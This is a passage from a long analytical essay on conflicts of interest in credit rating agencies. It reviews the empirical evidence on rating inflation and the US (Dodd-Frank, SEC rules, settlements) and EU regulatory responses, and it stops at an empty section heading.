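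A large issuer might have got these results without any favors. If its staff knew an agency's model well, they could have filled a pool with loans that looked safer in the model than they were. The agency would then have unknowingly overrated the securities.

*Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) measures the commercial relationship more directly, using the amount of business each issuer gave each agency. For example, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more than it gave Fitch over the period, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same amount. Because the same issuer can give different amounts to different agencies, Efing and Hau could control for constant traits of the issuer that affect its ratings generally, such as skill or reputation. They also controlled for late payments on the loans, cash reserves and guarantees.

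Their data cover more than 6,500 mortgage- and asset-backed securities from 1999 to 2011. To get a single figure for each deal, they replaced each tranche's rating with the interest premium investors typically demanded for that grade and took a weighted average. When an issuer and an agency shared one standard deviation more business, the premium implied by the agency's ratings was lower by 41% of the sample average. The effect was larger for complex deals and in the boom years of 2004–06, as the theory predicts, and it appeared at all three agencies. The main analysis covers 620 European deals but only 52 North American ones, so it is better evidence about issuer payment in general than about American subprime mortgages.

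It is less certain that close relationships cause high ratings. An issuer will bring more work to an agency that honestly takes a favorable view of its loans, so high ratings can also lead to a close relationship. Bolton and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Faltin-Traeger, which found that repeat issuers were more likely to stay with an agency that had given them a favorable early rating.

Evidence from India partly answers this objection. Since 2010, Indian regulators have required agencies to disclose whether they sell other services to the companies they rate. Baghai and Becker used these disclosures to compare different agencies' ratings of the same debt. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, a blog post on this research, reports that agencies with other business from a company rated its debt about 0.3 notches higher than agencies without it. The gap grew with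 the fees. Within each broad rating category, companies that bought other services defaulted more often, which suggests that the higher ratings did not simply reflect better knowledge of those companies.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund compared Moody's ratings of different kinds of debt from 1980 to 2010. Structured securities, Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, defaulted far more often than other debt with the same grade, and Moody's downgraded them more than ten times as often as it upgraded them. City and state bonds brought in the least revenue and defaulted much less often, and Moody's upgraded them slightly more often than it downgraded them.

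The ranking is weak evidence that agencies loosened ratings to win business, because it compares only a few classes of debt and the housing crash hit one of them much harder than the rest. An honest agency that misjudged house prices would have produced much the same ranking. The study better supports the narrower claim that the same letter grade meant different risks for mortgage securities and city bonds.

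### What people at the agencies wrote and said

Internal documents come closer to showing motive than any of these statistics. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published several in its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. In May 2004, an S&P employee e-mailed colleagues that the agency had just lost a large mortgage deal from the bank Mizuho to Moody's because S&P had asked for much more credit support. The employee wanted the problem dealt with before the next deals. That August, another S&P e-mail described a meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for real-estate CDOs because of the threat of losing deals.

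A memorandum of July 2004 gave S&P's "Client Value Managers", who looked after commercial relationships, a role in discussions of rating criteria. Efing and Hau quote the memorandum, which appears in the Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P. It is hard to see why the people responsible for keeping issuers happy should help decide how strict the agency should be, though it is reasonable for an agency to ask issuers for information about their securities.

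Former managers at Moody's described the same pressure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team that rated CDOs of asset-backed securities, recalled in testimony cited by Griffin and colleagues that he had managed to turn down only one questionable deal, and that the banker promptly got the two AAA ratings he wanted from another agency. Gary Witt, another former manager, said that banks would threaten to drop an agency from a deal to gain leverage in disputes.

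Senior management knew about the problem. Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, wrote in an October 2007 memorandum that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes his explanation that issuers wanted high ratings, investors did not want downgrades, and bankers tried to game the agencies for a slightly better price.

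S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that SEC examiners had found no evidence that the company compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang wrote in 2009 that this seemed correct, since the examiners had gone through more than two million e-mails and found only a few embarrassing ones. Documents that came out later make this defense much less convincing, at least for S&P's criteria. They show staff connecting the strictness of the criteria to lost business and discussing what to do about it. The documents don't show how many ratings changed as a result, or by how much.

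### Bad models and falling house prices

The main rival explanation is that the agencies believed their ratings but misjudged house prices and how many loans would default together. They had little experience of subprime lending in a falling market, and they might have made the same errors no matter who paid them.

The pattern of downgrades fits this explanation well. Securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans accounted for 64% of all downgrades of structured securities in 2007 and 2008, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz's *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010). CDOs of asset-backed securities accounted for 42% of write-downs at financial institutions worldwide. These securities were the most exposed to a mistake about house prices.

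The catering effects also look too small to explain the mass downgrades of AAA-rated CDOs. If the agency in Griffin and Tang's study had always followed its model, the average AAA tranche would have been about 63% of the deal instead of about 75%. In a national downturn, those extra 12 points of protection would not have done much for a CDO made of junior mortgage tranches. Catering can explain why AAA tranches were somewhat too large, but the agencies would have needed very different assumptions to avoid the mass downgrades.

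Yet bad forecasting doesn't easily excuse some of the mistakes. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery studied securities backed by subprime and Alt-A mortgages (Alt-A falls between subprime and prime). According to a summary by He and colleagues, they found that simple measures of loan risk predicted defaults even among securities with the same rating. An agency with an honest but mistaken view of house prices should still have been able to tell a riskier pool from a safer one. Ashcraft and colleagues also found that standards slipped between 2005 and 2007, when the theory of catering predicts the greatest laxity. But haste or overwork during a boom could have had the same effects.

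Ospina and Uhlig dispute that the top mortgage ratings were disastrous, concluding that the agencies overrated AAA mortgage securities only modestly. Their *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) tracks the payments on mortgage securities without government backing that were issued up to 2008. By the end of 2013, the AAA-rated securities had lost an average of 2.3%, far less than the downgrades and the collapse in market prices had implied. AAA securities backed by subprime loans had done particularly well.

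Whether 2.3% is a small loss for AAA debt depends on how likely the housing crash was. As a rough yardstick, Fitch's standard for a AAA-rated CDO allowed a 0.08% chance of default over seven years, which limits the expected loss to 0.08% even if investors lose everything in every default. If such a crash happens in one seven-year period out of fifty, a 2.3% loss each time averages about 0.05% per period, which is within the limit. If it happens in one out of ten, the average is 0.23%, nearly three times the limit. The 2.3% figure also covers only mortgage securities, and the CDOs built from their junior tranches did far worse.

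Honest error and catering are therefore compatible, and the evidence favors a mixture. Mistaken assumptions about house prices and correlation probably caused most of the damage, while catering made the AAA tranches larger than even those assumptions allowed. The two can also reinforce each other. If an agency's model is too strict by mistake, the agency loses deals, bankers complain and somebody looks for the error, as S&P's staff did after losing the Mizuho deal. A mistake that makes the model too lenient brings in business and draws no complaints, so lenient errors survive over time even if every analyst is sincere.

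### Whether competition or upfront fees would help

More competition in the rating business, which politicians and regulators had long wanted, could make catering worse if catering comes from issuers' threat to hire another agency. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using the growth of Fitch, which had become a serious third competitor to Moody's and S&P in corporate bonds. As competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to bond yields, and predicted default less well. Because the change was in the older agencies' own ratings, it looks more like catering than shopping.

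The finding is open to dispute. If Fitch won most of its business in industries where ratings were high for other reasons, competition would appear to raise ratings even if it had no effect. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after the Canadian agency DBRS did.

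Theory is also ambiguous about whether competition inflates ratings. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, adding a second agency makes a single good rating less valuable, which weakens the temptation to inflate, but it also leaves each agency with less future profit to protect, which strengthens that temptation. Two agencies are often worse than one in the model, mainly because issuers can shop between them.

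Upfront fees address catering more directly. If the issuer must pay before it sees the rating, and must pay regardless of the result, the agency earns the same fee either way. Bolton and colleagues find that this removes the incentive to inflate ratings in their model, but does not stop issuers from shopping for them. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee might put in less effort. Their result also covers the fee for only one deal, and an arranger with fifty deals a year can pay in full for a disappointing rating and take the other forty-nine elsewhere.

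## What the Dodd-Frank Act required of rating agencies

The Dodd-Frank Act, the U.S. financial reform law of July 2010, left issuers free to choose and pay their rating agencies but was meant to keep that arrangement from affecting the ratings. It required agencies to disclose more, subjected them to yearly SEC examinations, separated their sales staff from their analysts, and made them easier to sue. Congress also told the SEC to study a system for assigning agencies to deals, and regulators to remove ratings from their own rules.

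The Act was one of four rounds of regulation.

| Date | Measure | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Credit Rating Agency Reform Act | Formal registration, disclosure duties, power to make rules on conflicts of interest |
| February and November 2009 | SEC rules | Ban on rating deals the agency helped design, access to deal data for agencies that were not hired |
| July 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Annual examinations, a dedicated SEC office, look-back reviews, greater liability |
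| August 2014 | SEC final rules | Detailed rules to carry out the 2010 Act, including the separation of sales from analysis |

The SEC adopted its initial rules for rating agencies in June 2007 and registered the first agencies under them that September. The mass downgrades had already begun by then, so the rules came too late to affect the boom. The SEC published its final rules under the Dodd-Frank Act on September 15, 2014, and several took effect only in June 2015, almost five years after Congress had asked for them.

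### Disclosure of methods and past performance

A registered agency must publish a general description of its methods, the histories of its ratings, and standardized figures on how often debts at each grade defaulted or moved to another grade. It must also attach a form to every rating action. Kane (2020), who then ran SEC supervision of the agencies, said in the speech *The SEC’s Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* that the form has 14 required items. They include the version of the method used, the quality of the data, and how sensitive the rating is to the agency's assumptions.

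The performance figures are meant to show when an agency's ratings are too high, and the form is meant to show when a rating depends on a fragile assumption. The form could have been valuable in 2006. For example, a buyer could have learned from it that a AAA tranche would drop to BBB if house prices fell by 10%, which the rating alone didn't show. The performance figures would have been much less useful because they measure past performance, and an agency's record looked best just before the crash.

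Disclosure also works only if people read it. In examinations that ended in September 2024, SEC staff found that one of the three large agencies had omitted a significant number of ratings from its published histories for several years, and that a small agency had issued forms with the wrong rating and the wrong company name. Such mistakes would probably have come to light sooner if many investors relied on these documents.

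A more specific requirement addresses the practice Griffin and Tang found in CDOs, where the agency approved AAA tranches larger than its own model supported. An agency must now record its reasons when it gives a structured security a rating materially different from the one its model implies, if the model was a substantial part of the rating process. In the 2024 examinations, examiners found that one large agency and one medium-sized agency had each failed to do so for a deal. The medium-sized agency argued that its model had not been a substantial part of the process, but the examiners disagreed after interviewing the analysts.

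That record is for SEC examiners, and investors cannot see it. In 2020, Kane's office was considering whether agencies should disclose more about departures from their methods. Such disclosure seems more useful than another general description of a model, because investors could later check whether the upward adjustments had been justified.

### Annual examinations

The Act ordered the SEC to set up an Office of Credit Ratings, which opened in 2012, and to examine every registered agency at least once a year. Each examination must cover eight areas, including conflicts of interest, internal controls, complaints, and whether the agency followed its own methods. Examiners pick a sample of rating actions, compare the files with the agency's written procedures, and send the agency a private letter with their findings and recommendations. The following year they check what the agency has done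 in response. They can refer serious matters to the SEC's enforcement division.

Examiners can't tell an agency that its method is bad, because the 2006 ban on regulating the substance of ratings still applies. Suppose a pool of loans needs 15% credit support below the AAA tranche, but an agency's published method requires only 5%. The agency complies with the rules if it applies that method faithfully and keeps good records. If its analysts see the danger and insist on 15% without documenting why, it breaks them. Examinations therefore target catering to issuers when it involves departing from an agency's own standards, but do little about standards that are too low to begin with.

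One provision of Dodd-Frank comes close to having the SEC judge the accuracy of ratings. The SEC may suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to produce ratings with integrity. In deciding this, it must consider whether the agency's ratings have been inaccurate over a sustained period. The SEC does not appear to have used this power against any agency. To do so, it would have to decide how much inaccuracy to tolerate, and after a rare crash it would have difficulty telling whether the ratings were bad or the agency was unlucky.

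The examinations seem to have improved the agencies' compliance. In 2011, the first reported year, every agency had failed in some respect to follow its rating procedures. Kane dates a noticeable improvement to the 2013 report, citing stronger compliance officers, more board involvement and better documentation. But according to Carrier Management (2013), the same report found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that four smaller ones had failed to separate analysis from business.

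The SEC does not name the agencies in these reports. GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters* recounts one report's description of an agency that delayed downgrading several structured deals so that the issuers could rearrange them and avoid the downgrade. Investors would want to know which agency did this, and withholding its name also spares it the damage to its reputation that is supposed to deter such conduct.

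There is a reasonable case for anonymity. The findings are staff opinions, which no court or commissioner has tested, and agencies may be more willing to report their own mistakes if they don't expect to be publicly named. Kane noted a rise in such self-reporting. The January 2025 staff report also offers some support, since agencies had self-reported two of its three most serious findings.

That report covers examinations of ten agencies, mostly of their work in 2023, and eight of the ten had at least one finding. (The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page lists one newer staff report, from April 2026.) SEC staff classed three findings as material because they could undermine the quality or objectivity of ratings or might involve fraud. At a large agency, an analyst voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The agency convened a new committee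 and eventually dismissed the analyst. At a medium-sized agency, analysts failed for about five years to apply all the relevant methods to one borrower, although several rating committees discussed it during that time. The third finding, at a small agency, involved sales staff.

The first two cases look more like personal misconduct and carelessness than attempts to please an issuer. Such problems are worth catching, but they did not bring down the mortgage ratings. The report also shows how slowly the process can work. In 2022, examiners found that a small agency had apparently rated something without gathering and analyzing all the material facts. In 2023, they told the agency that its remedy was inadequate, and by the end of the 2024 examination it had done nothing more.

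### Keeping sales away from analysis

Before the crisis, S&P had included the managers of its commercial relationships in discussions of rating criteria. The SEC began to rule out such arrangements in February 2009, when it barred analysts from negotiating fees and barred agencies from rating deals whose structure they had advised on. The 2014 rules went further by prohibiting an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating if anyone who helps determine it, or helps develop or approve the method used to produce it, also takes part in sales or marketing or "is influenced by sales or marketing considerations".

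The rule formally bans catering, but in practice the SEC can enforce it only where somebody leaves evidence of the influence, usually in a message. An analyst can know that a bank brings the agency fifty deals a year without getting an e-mail from the sales department. Under the rule, senior managers also remain responsible for the firm's profits, and they still decide which analysts to promote and how many to hire.

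The SEC has found clear failures to keep ratings separate from sales. In May 2020 Morningstar Credit Ratings paid $3.5 million to settle charges that analysts in its asset-backed group had pursued business in 2015 and 2016 by contacting prospective clients, holding marketing calls and offering to provide indicative ratings.

A case against S&P is closer to the pressure that analysts described before 2008. In 2017 S&P made a calculation error in its preliminary feedback to an issuer on a mortgage security. When S&P's analysts later rated the deal, the commercial staff responsible for the issuer pressed them to keep to the earlier figure. S&P itself reported the matter to the SEC and paid $20 million in November 2022. Banks in the CMBS market had likewise expected a hired agency to stay close to its first figure. Once an issuer has chosen an agency because of its preliminary opinion, correcting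 that opinion becomes a commercial problem as well as an analytical one.

The third material finding in the January 2025 report was of the same kind. A senior employee involved in sales at a small agency told an analyst that the agency needed to take certain actions on numerous ratings, and the agency hastily convened an unscheduled committee to take them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence ratings, but its independent directors sent the employee a warning letter. A year earlier, examiners had criticized a small agency for performance measures that rewarded analysts for speed regardless of quality and appeared to serve sales goals. Such measures are a more effective way around the barrier between sales and analysis than an e-mail, because no salesperson has to contact an analyst.

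A 2007 rule that predates the Dodd-Frank Act limits an agency's dependence on any one client. It bars the agency from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the last fiscal year. In March 2026, the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones, a small agency that expected an insurer to pass the limit because the insurer had asked for a large number of extra ratings by the end of 2025. The SEC (2026) reasoned that such a client could have substantial influence over the agency, and that the risk was greater because Egan-Jones delivers most ratings of this kind privately, which gives outsiders little chance to spot a suspicious one.

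The SEC had been more lenient with two other small agencies, Kroll and Morningstar. It exempted them for several years, starting in 2011 and 2012, because they wanted to compete with the three large agencies in CMBS. That market had few arrangers, so a newcomer could hardly avoid depending on a handful of clients. The exemptions make some sense as competition policy, but they relaxed the protection against client influence where that influence was strongest.

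The limit is so high that it rarely affects a large agency. Even an arranger that supplied a fifth of Moody's revenue from structured securities in 2006 would have accounted for less than 9% of the agency's total revenue. The rule would therefore have permitted a relationship in which one bank could threaten to withdraw a long series of deals.

Look-back reviews address an analyst's personal conflict of interest, since the analyst may rate an issuer leniently in the hope of a job there. When an analyst leaves to work for an issuer, underwriter or sponsor whose debt the analyst helped to rate, the agency must review the analyst's work from the preceding year. If it finds that the conflict influenced a rating, it must promptly publish either a revised rating or a confirmation of the old one, and disclose the conflict.

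These reviews are weak because only a successful job applicant triggers one. If an analyst favors five banks and gets a job at one of them, the ratings of the other four go unexamined. The agency also has to judge its own past work, and a finding of influence would embarrass it and might lead to lawsuits. Reviews may still discourage the most blatant favors, since an analyst's new employer would not want its rating revised.

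### Rule 17g-5 and the agencies that were not hired

All of these measures are meant to control what happens inside the agency that the issuer has hired. One part of Rule 17g-5, the SEC's conflict-of-interest rule, is instead meant to bring in a second opinion that the issuer did not choose. It applies to structured securities and predates Dodd-Frank. SEC staff presented a package of rating rules to the commissioners on September 17, 2009 (Gallagher, Roy and colleagues, *Staff Statements at SEC Open Meeting*, 2009), and the SEC issued the final text on November 23.

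Suppose a bank is arranging a $1 billion mortgage deal and has asked Moody's and S&P to rate it.

1. The bank posts all the information that it gives those two agencies on a password-protected website, at the same time as it gives it to them. It keeps posting for as long as they monitor the deal.
2. Moody's and S&P each maintain a list of the deals they are in the process of rating, with the address of the bank's site, and open the list to other registered agencies.
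3. Fitch, which the bank did not hire, certifies to the SEC that it will keep the data confidential and use them only to produce or monitor ratings. It then gets access to the site.
4. Fitch may publish an unsolicited rating. If Moody's and S&P have given a tranche AAA and Fitch gives it A, buyers will want to know why.

The idea is good in theory. A bank that shopped for ratings could no longer be sure of hiding the strictest opinion, and an agency that loosened its standards would risk exposure by a competitor with the same data. Even a few unsolicited ratings might be enough, because the hired agencies wouldn't know in advance which deals a competitor would check.

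Very few seem to have appeared. No official running count is widely available, but by 2019 the SEC had received comments suggesting that the program was not achieving its goals, and it told its staff to evaluate the whole program.

The incentives explain the silence fairly well. Suppose rating the deal costs Fitch $200,000 in analysts' time. Nobody pays for the rating, and investors can read it for free because Fitch has to publish it for it to have any effect. If a harsh rating also lowers Fitch's chance of winning the bank's next deal by ten percentage points, and that deal's fee is $1.5 million, Fitch loses another $150,000 on average. A favorable rating would avoid the second cost, but investors who already have two AAA ratings would learn little from a third.

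Fitch would also have to expect its competitors to do the same on its own deals. And investors might discount a critical rating from an agency that had just lost the work, since the loss gives it a motive to find fault.

A condition of access makes matters worse by requiring an agency that looks at the data for ten or more securities in a year to rate at least 10% of them. The condition stops agencies from using the websites only to find out how lenient they must be to win business next time, which is a real danger. But an agency that wanted to search fifty deals for a bad one would have to produce at least five ratings, or $1 million of unpaid work at the cost assumed above. It also cannot use the data just to write a short critical commentary, which would cost much less than a full rating and might serve investors nearly as well.

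Kane raised this point at an industry conference in Las Vegas on February 24, 2020, and asked whether the rule was fulfilling its purpose, whether agencies should be able to use the data for commentaries, and whether there were other ways to address the conflict. GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5* treated the speech as a hint that the SEC might reconsider the rule, although the formal instruction to evaluate it dates from August 2019. The SEC does not appear to have changed the program since then. Its one substantial amendment, also in August 2019, permanently exempted deals that foreign issuers sell outside the United States, which temporary exemptions had covered since May 2010.

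### Liability and the Ford Credit letter

Congress also tried to make it easier for investors to sue agencies over bad ratings. Before 2010, an investor suing an agency for securities fraud had to include facts in the first filing that strongly suggested the agency had knowingly or recklessly deceived investors. That is hard to do without the agency's internal documents, which a plaintiff normally gets only after the court has allowed the case to proceed. Agencies also argued that their ratings were opinions on matters of public concern, with the same constitutional protection as a newspaper editorial.

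Under Dodd-Frank, a complaint against a rating agency now need only set out facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to reasonably investigate the facts its own method relied on, or failed to have them verified by a competent source independent of the issuer and the underwriter.

Suppose a pension fund lost money on a AAA mortgage tranche. The rating agency's method relied on borrowers' stated incomes, and the agency never followed up on reports that many of those incomes were false. Under the old standard, the fund would have had to show reason to think the agency doubted its own rating, but under the new one, the agency's failure to follow up might be enough for the case to proceed. The fund would still have to prove the rest of its claim, including that the rating caused its loss.

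The new standard covers facts about the loans but not forecasts. An agency would have met it even if it had carefully checked every borrower's income and then assumed that house prices would never fall nationwide. The provision would therefore have failed to address the main problem in the mortgage market, even if courts had applied it generously.

Dodd-Frank took a far more drastic step by repealing Rule 436(g), which since the early 1980s had let issuers print the official rating agencies' ratings in their offering documents without making the agencies liable as experts. A company that sells securities to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC. If the statement contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the people responsible for it, including experts, such as accountants, who agreed to let the issuer cite their work. Buyers don't have to prove that an expert meant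 to deceive anyone. To avoid liability, the expert must prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for what it wrote.

Dodd-Frank abolished the exemption when President Obama signed it on July 21, 2010. Issuers then needed a rating agency's written consent to include its rating in a registration statement, and an agency that consented would be liable as an expert. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all refused to consent.

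Their refusal made commercial sense. Suppose an agency earns $500,000 for rating a deal and, at worst, has to compensate buyers for a $100 million loss. If the chance of that is more than one in 200, the expected cost is greater than the fee. The agencies could in principle have charged more or investigated more thoroughly, as accountants do, but they could also hope that the market would give way first.

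For ordinary corporate bonds the refusal hardly mattered, because companies could leave the rating out of the registration statement and investors could look it up. For asset-backed securities, however, SEC rules required the issuer to disclose in the prospectus any rating on which the sale depended, and nearly all such sales depended on one. Issuers could not meet this requirement without the agencies' consent. Public sales of new asset-backed securities stopped, which threatened the supply of car loans and credit card lending that those sales financed.

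The freeze lasted about a day. On July 22, SEC staff told Ford Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, in a letter that they would not recommend enforcement action if it left the ratings out of its prospectus. Other issuers could also rely on the letter. Ratings still appeared in separate marketing documents, where the agencies did not face expert liability, and sales resumed.

The staff originally limited this relief to six months, until January 24, 2011, but in November 2010 they extended it until further notice. No such notice seems to have followed, so the relief apparently still stands. Rule 436(g) remains formally repealed, but the staff letter has kept the agencies almost as safe from expert liability as they were before in asset-backed securities, the market where the repeal mattered most.

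The letter was defensible in July 2010, when the economy was still weak and shutting down consumer lending to discipline rating agencies would have been a poor way to protect the public. But that emergency explains six months of relief much better than sixteen years. The SEC could have set a date for withdrawing the letter, giving agencies and issuers time to agree on higher fees and better checks. Or it could have openly dropped the disclosure requirement after public comment and accepted that the repeal would have little effect.

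The agencies' fears may also have been exaggerated. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a pharmacy company's registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An issuer can still be liable if it omits facts about how it reached the opinion and the omission misleads a reasonable investor. Applied to ratings, that reasoning would protect an agency that made an honest but bad forecast and expose to liability one that hid a departure from its own model. That would be a fairly sensible distinction, but courts have had little occasion to apply it because the agencies don't consent to the use of their ratings.

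### Settlements and sanctions

The largest penalties did not arise from Dodd-Frank. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P under a 1989 law on fraud affecting banks, over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs between 2004 and 2007. S&P settled two years later for $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit to breaking the law, but it agreed to a statement of facts acknowledging that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models and that it had kept issuing high ratings despite growing awareness of problems with the securities.

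In January 2017, Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million to settle with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that it had applied more lenient standards to some structured securities than the ones it had published, without telling the public. Eight years earlier, Griffin and Tang had inferred something similar from one large agency's CDO ratings.

The settlements were large for the rating business, but perhaps not compared with the revenue at stake. Moody's paid slightly less than it had earned from structured securities in 2006 alone, and it paid a decade later. The companies and their current shareholders bore the cost, and none of the managers who had overseen the ratings had to contribute.

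SEC penalties have been much smaller. The most revealing was for ratings S&P issued after Dodd-Frank became law. In 2011 S&P told investors it was using one method to calculate whether the income from commercial properties would cover the loan payments, but it used a looser one that required less credit support. That July it pulled its ratings from a $1.5 billion deal, and banks then largely stopped hiring it for such work. In January 2015 S&P paid the SEC $58 million and the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts $19 million over this and related matters, and agreed not to rate the main type of commercial mortgage-backed security for a year. S&P had been shut out of part of the market and wanted to get back in, so it was still tempted to loosen its standards to win business, even after the crisis and the new law.

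Other cases have been about controls and records. Moody's paid $16.25 million in August 2018, mostly over errors in mortgage models that had led it to correct more than 650 ratings. In September 2024, six agencies paid more than $49 million in total for failing to keep electronic messages about ratings. S&P's share was $20 million, the same amount it paid two years earlier for letting commercial staff press its analysts. The equal penalties make sense because the SEC uses such messages to prove sales pressure, and the rule on sales influence is close to unenforceable if staff can discuss ratings in texts that nobody keeps.

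Egan-Jones has received the heaviest sanctions relative to its size. In January 2013 the SEC barred it for at least 18 months from rating asset-backed and government securities as a registered agency. The SEC had accused it of lying in its application about its experience with these securities, according to *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*. In June 2022 the agency and its founder, Sean Egan, paid about $2 million in penalties over the 10% revenue limit and over Egan's part in a rating after sales considerations had influenced him.

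Egan-Jones applied to return to the two markets in October 2025 and completed its application the following January, according to the SEC's order on the case. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the agency had the financial and managerial resources to produce ratings with integrity, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). The SEC rejected the application on August 12. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected to be able to address the concerns. It can still rate companies, banks and insurers. Decisions on individual firms have been the SEC's most visible recent activity on rating agencies, and it does not appear to have substantively changed its rules for them in 2025 or 2026.

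No large agency has lost its registration, even for a single class of securities. S&P came closest, with its year away from CMBS. The SEC would find it hard to revoke a large agency's registration because many investment funds have guidelines that require ratings from the large three by name. If Moody's or S&P lost its registration, borrowers and investors would suffer immediately, much as they did in July 2010, when the agencies withheld their consent and the SEC backed down the next day.

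## European rules on supervision, rotation and second ratings

The European Union limited how long an agency could keep rating new securities for the same client, which the United States did not do. It also required two ratings for structured securities and put all agencies under one supervisor. But issuers still chose and paid the agencies, and by the time the limit became law, the market it covered had no new business.

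| Regulation | Adopted | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1060/2009 | September 2009 | Registration, rules of conduct, independent directors, rotation of analysts |
| 513/2011 | May 2011 | Supervision by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) |
| 462/2013 | May 2013 | Rotation of agencies, two ratings for structured securities, ownership limits, civil liability |

### One supervisor for every agency

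The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) makes registration valuable, much as the SEC's list does. Banks, insurers and investment funds can use a rating to comply with EU financial law only if it comes from a registered agency, or from a foreign one that the EU accepts through a separate procedure. Panels of national regulators handled the first applications and registered 31 agencies. The 2011 regulation gave the job to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, which has been the sole supervisor since July of that year.

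To register, an agency needs a supervisory board with at least a third of its members independent, a compliance department, and a team that reviews the rating models independently of the analysts who use them. Small agencies can apply for exemptions. ESMA's *Competition, choice and conflicts of interest in the credit rating industry* (2015), its formal advice to the European Commission on how the rules were working, credits these requirements with real improvements. Several agencies had to create a review team or properly separate analysts from sales staff.

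Agencies did not always keep commercial and analytical work separate. In a 2013 investigation of government debt ratings, ESMA found that at one agency, at least one director with commercial duties had discussed ratings with senior analysts and voted on them. In a later investigation of structured securities, it found analysts testing the models they used themselves. Like SEC staff, ESMA did not name the agencies.

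ESMA's powers are limited in much the same way as the SEC's. It can check that an agency's method is rigorous, applied consistently and tested against past results, but it can't reject a method as unsuitable, and it told the Commission that it should not have that power. Testing against past results is a useful extra requirement, but it would have given little warning in 2006, as would the performance figures that agencies publish in the United States.

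The fines were also small. For the most serious breaches, including many conflicts of interest, the 2013 regulation sets a basic fine of €500,000 to €750,000. ESMA can raise or lower it for aggravating or mitigating circumstances, up to 20% of the agency's annual turnover. Three agencies each earned more than €100 million in the EU in 2015, so the top basic fine was less than 1% of their EU revenue. ESMA asked for upper limits five times as high.

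By the end of June 2015, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) had completed only two enforcement cases against rating agencies. In 2014 it publicly reprimanded S&P for an e-mail alert that wrongly told subscribers S&P had downgraded France, but imposed no fine because it did not find negligence. In June 2015 it fined the Canadian agency DBRS €30,000 for poor record-keeping. Later fines were larger, including about €5.1 million for Fitch in 2019 and €3.7 million for Moody's in 2021, both over conflicts of interest involving the agencies' shareholders.

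### How rotation shrank to re-securitizations

The 2009 regulation made agencies rotate their analysts to keep them from growing too close to clients. That does little about catering, since the new analyst works for the same firm, which still wants the client's fees. In November 2011 the Commission therefore proposed rotating the agencies themselves. Its plan would generally have required issuers to change agencies every three years, and would have covered companies as well as structured securities.

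The Council, which represents the member states, circulated a political agreement in December 2012 (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2012), and Parliament adopted its position the next month. The final law, *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), applies rotation only to re-securitizations. These securities, such as CDOs built from mortgage tranches, are backed by pools that include tranches of other structured securities.

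In the preamble, lawmakers still described how an agency might rate a company too favorably to keep its business, but they left companies out of the rule. They gave several reasons for starting with re-securitizations. These had performed badly in the crisis, and they supplied little of the banks' funding, so a mistake would do limited damage. Each deal was also largely unique, so a new agency would lose little by lacking experience with earlier ones.

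The rule limits how long an agency can rate new deals backed by assets from the same originator, the firm that made or acquired the underlying loans. Lawmakers tied the limit to the originator because the legal issuer is usually a shell company set up for one deal, and a limit tied to the shell would never take effect.

Suppose a bank's loans end up in a series of re-securitizations, and S&P signs a contract to rate them in January 2014.

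1. S&P can rate new deals backed by the bank's assets until January 2018.
2. It must then stay away for as long as the contract lasted, up to a maximum of four years, so it can return in January 2022. Agencies in the same group must stay away too.
3. It may go on monitoring the deals it has already rated, and the client may go on paying it to do so.
4. It may also publish unsolicited ratings of the bank's new deals during the ban.

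An agency is exempt from the rotation rule if its whole group has fewer than 50 employees working on ratings or earns less than €10 million a year from them. Without this exemption, a new agency would have to give up its first clients just as it was getting established.

Rotation is not required if at least four agencies each rate more than 10% of the originator's outstanding re-securitizations. Lawmakers reasoned that such an originator already gets a variety of opinions. But the threshold is low. An originator with 20 outstanding deals could have Moody's and S&P both rate 17 of them, and Fitch and DBRS both rate the other three. All four agencies would then exceed 10%, and Moody's and S&P could each keep rating 85% of the deals indefinitely.

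### What a fixed term would change

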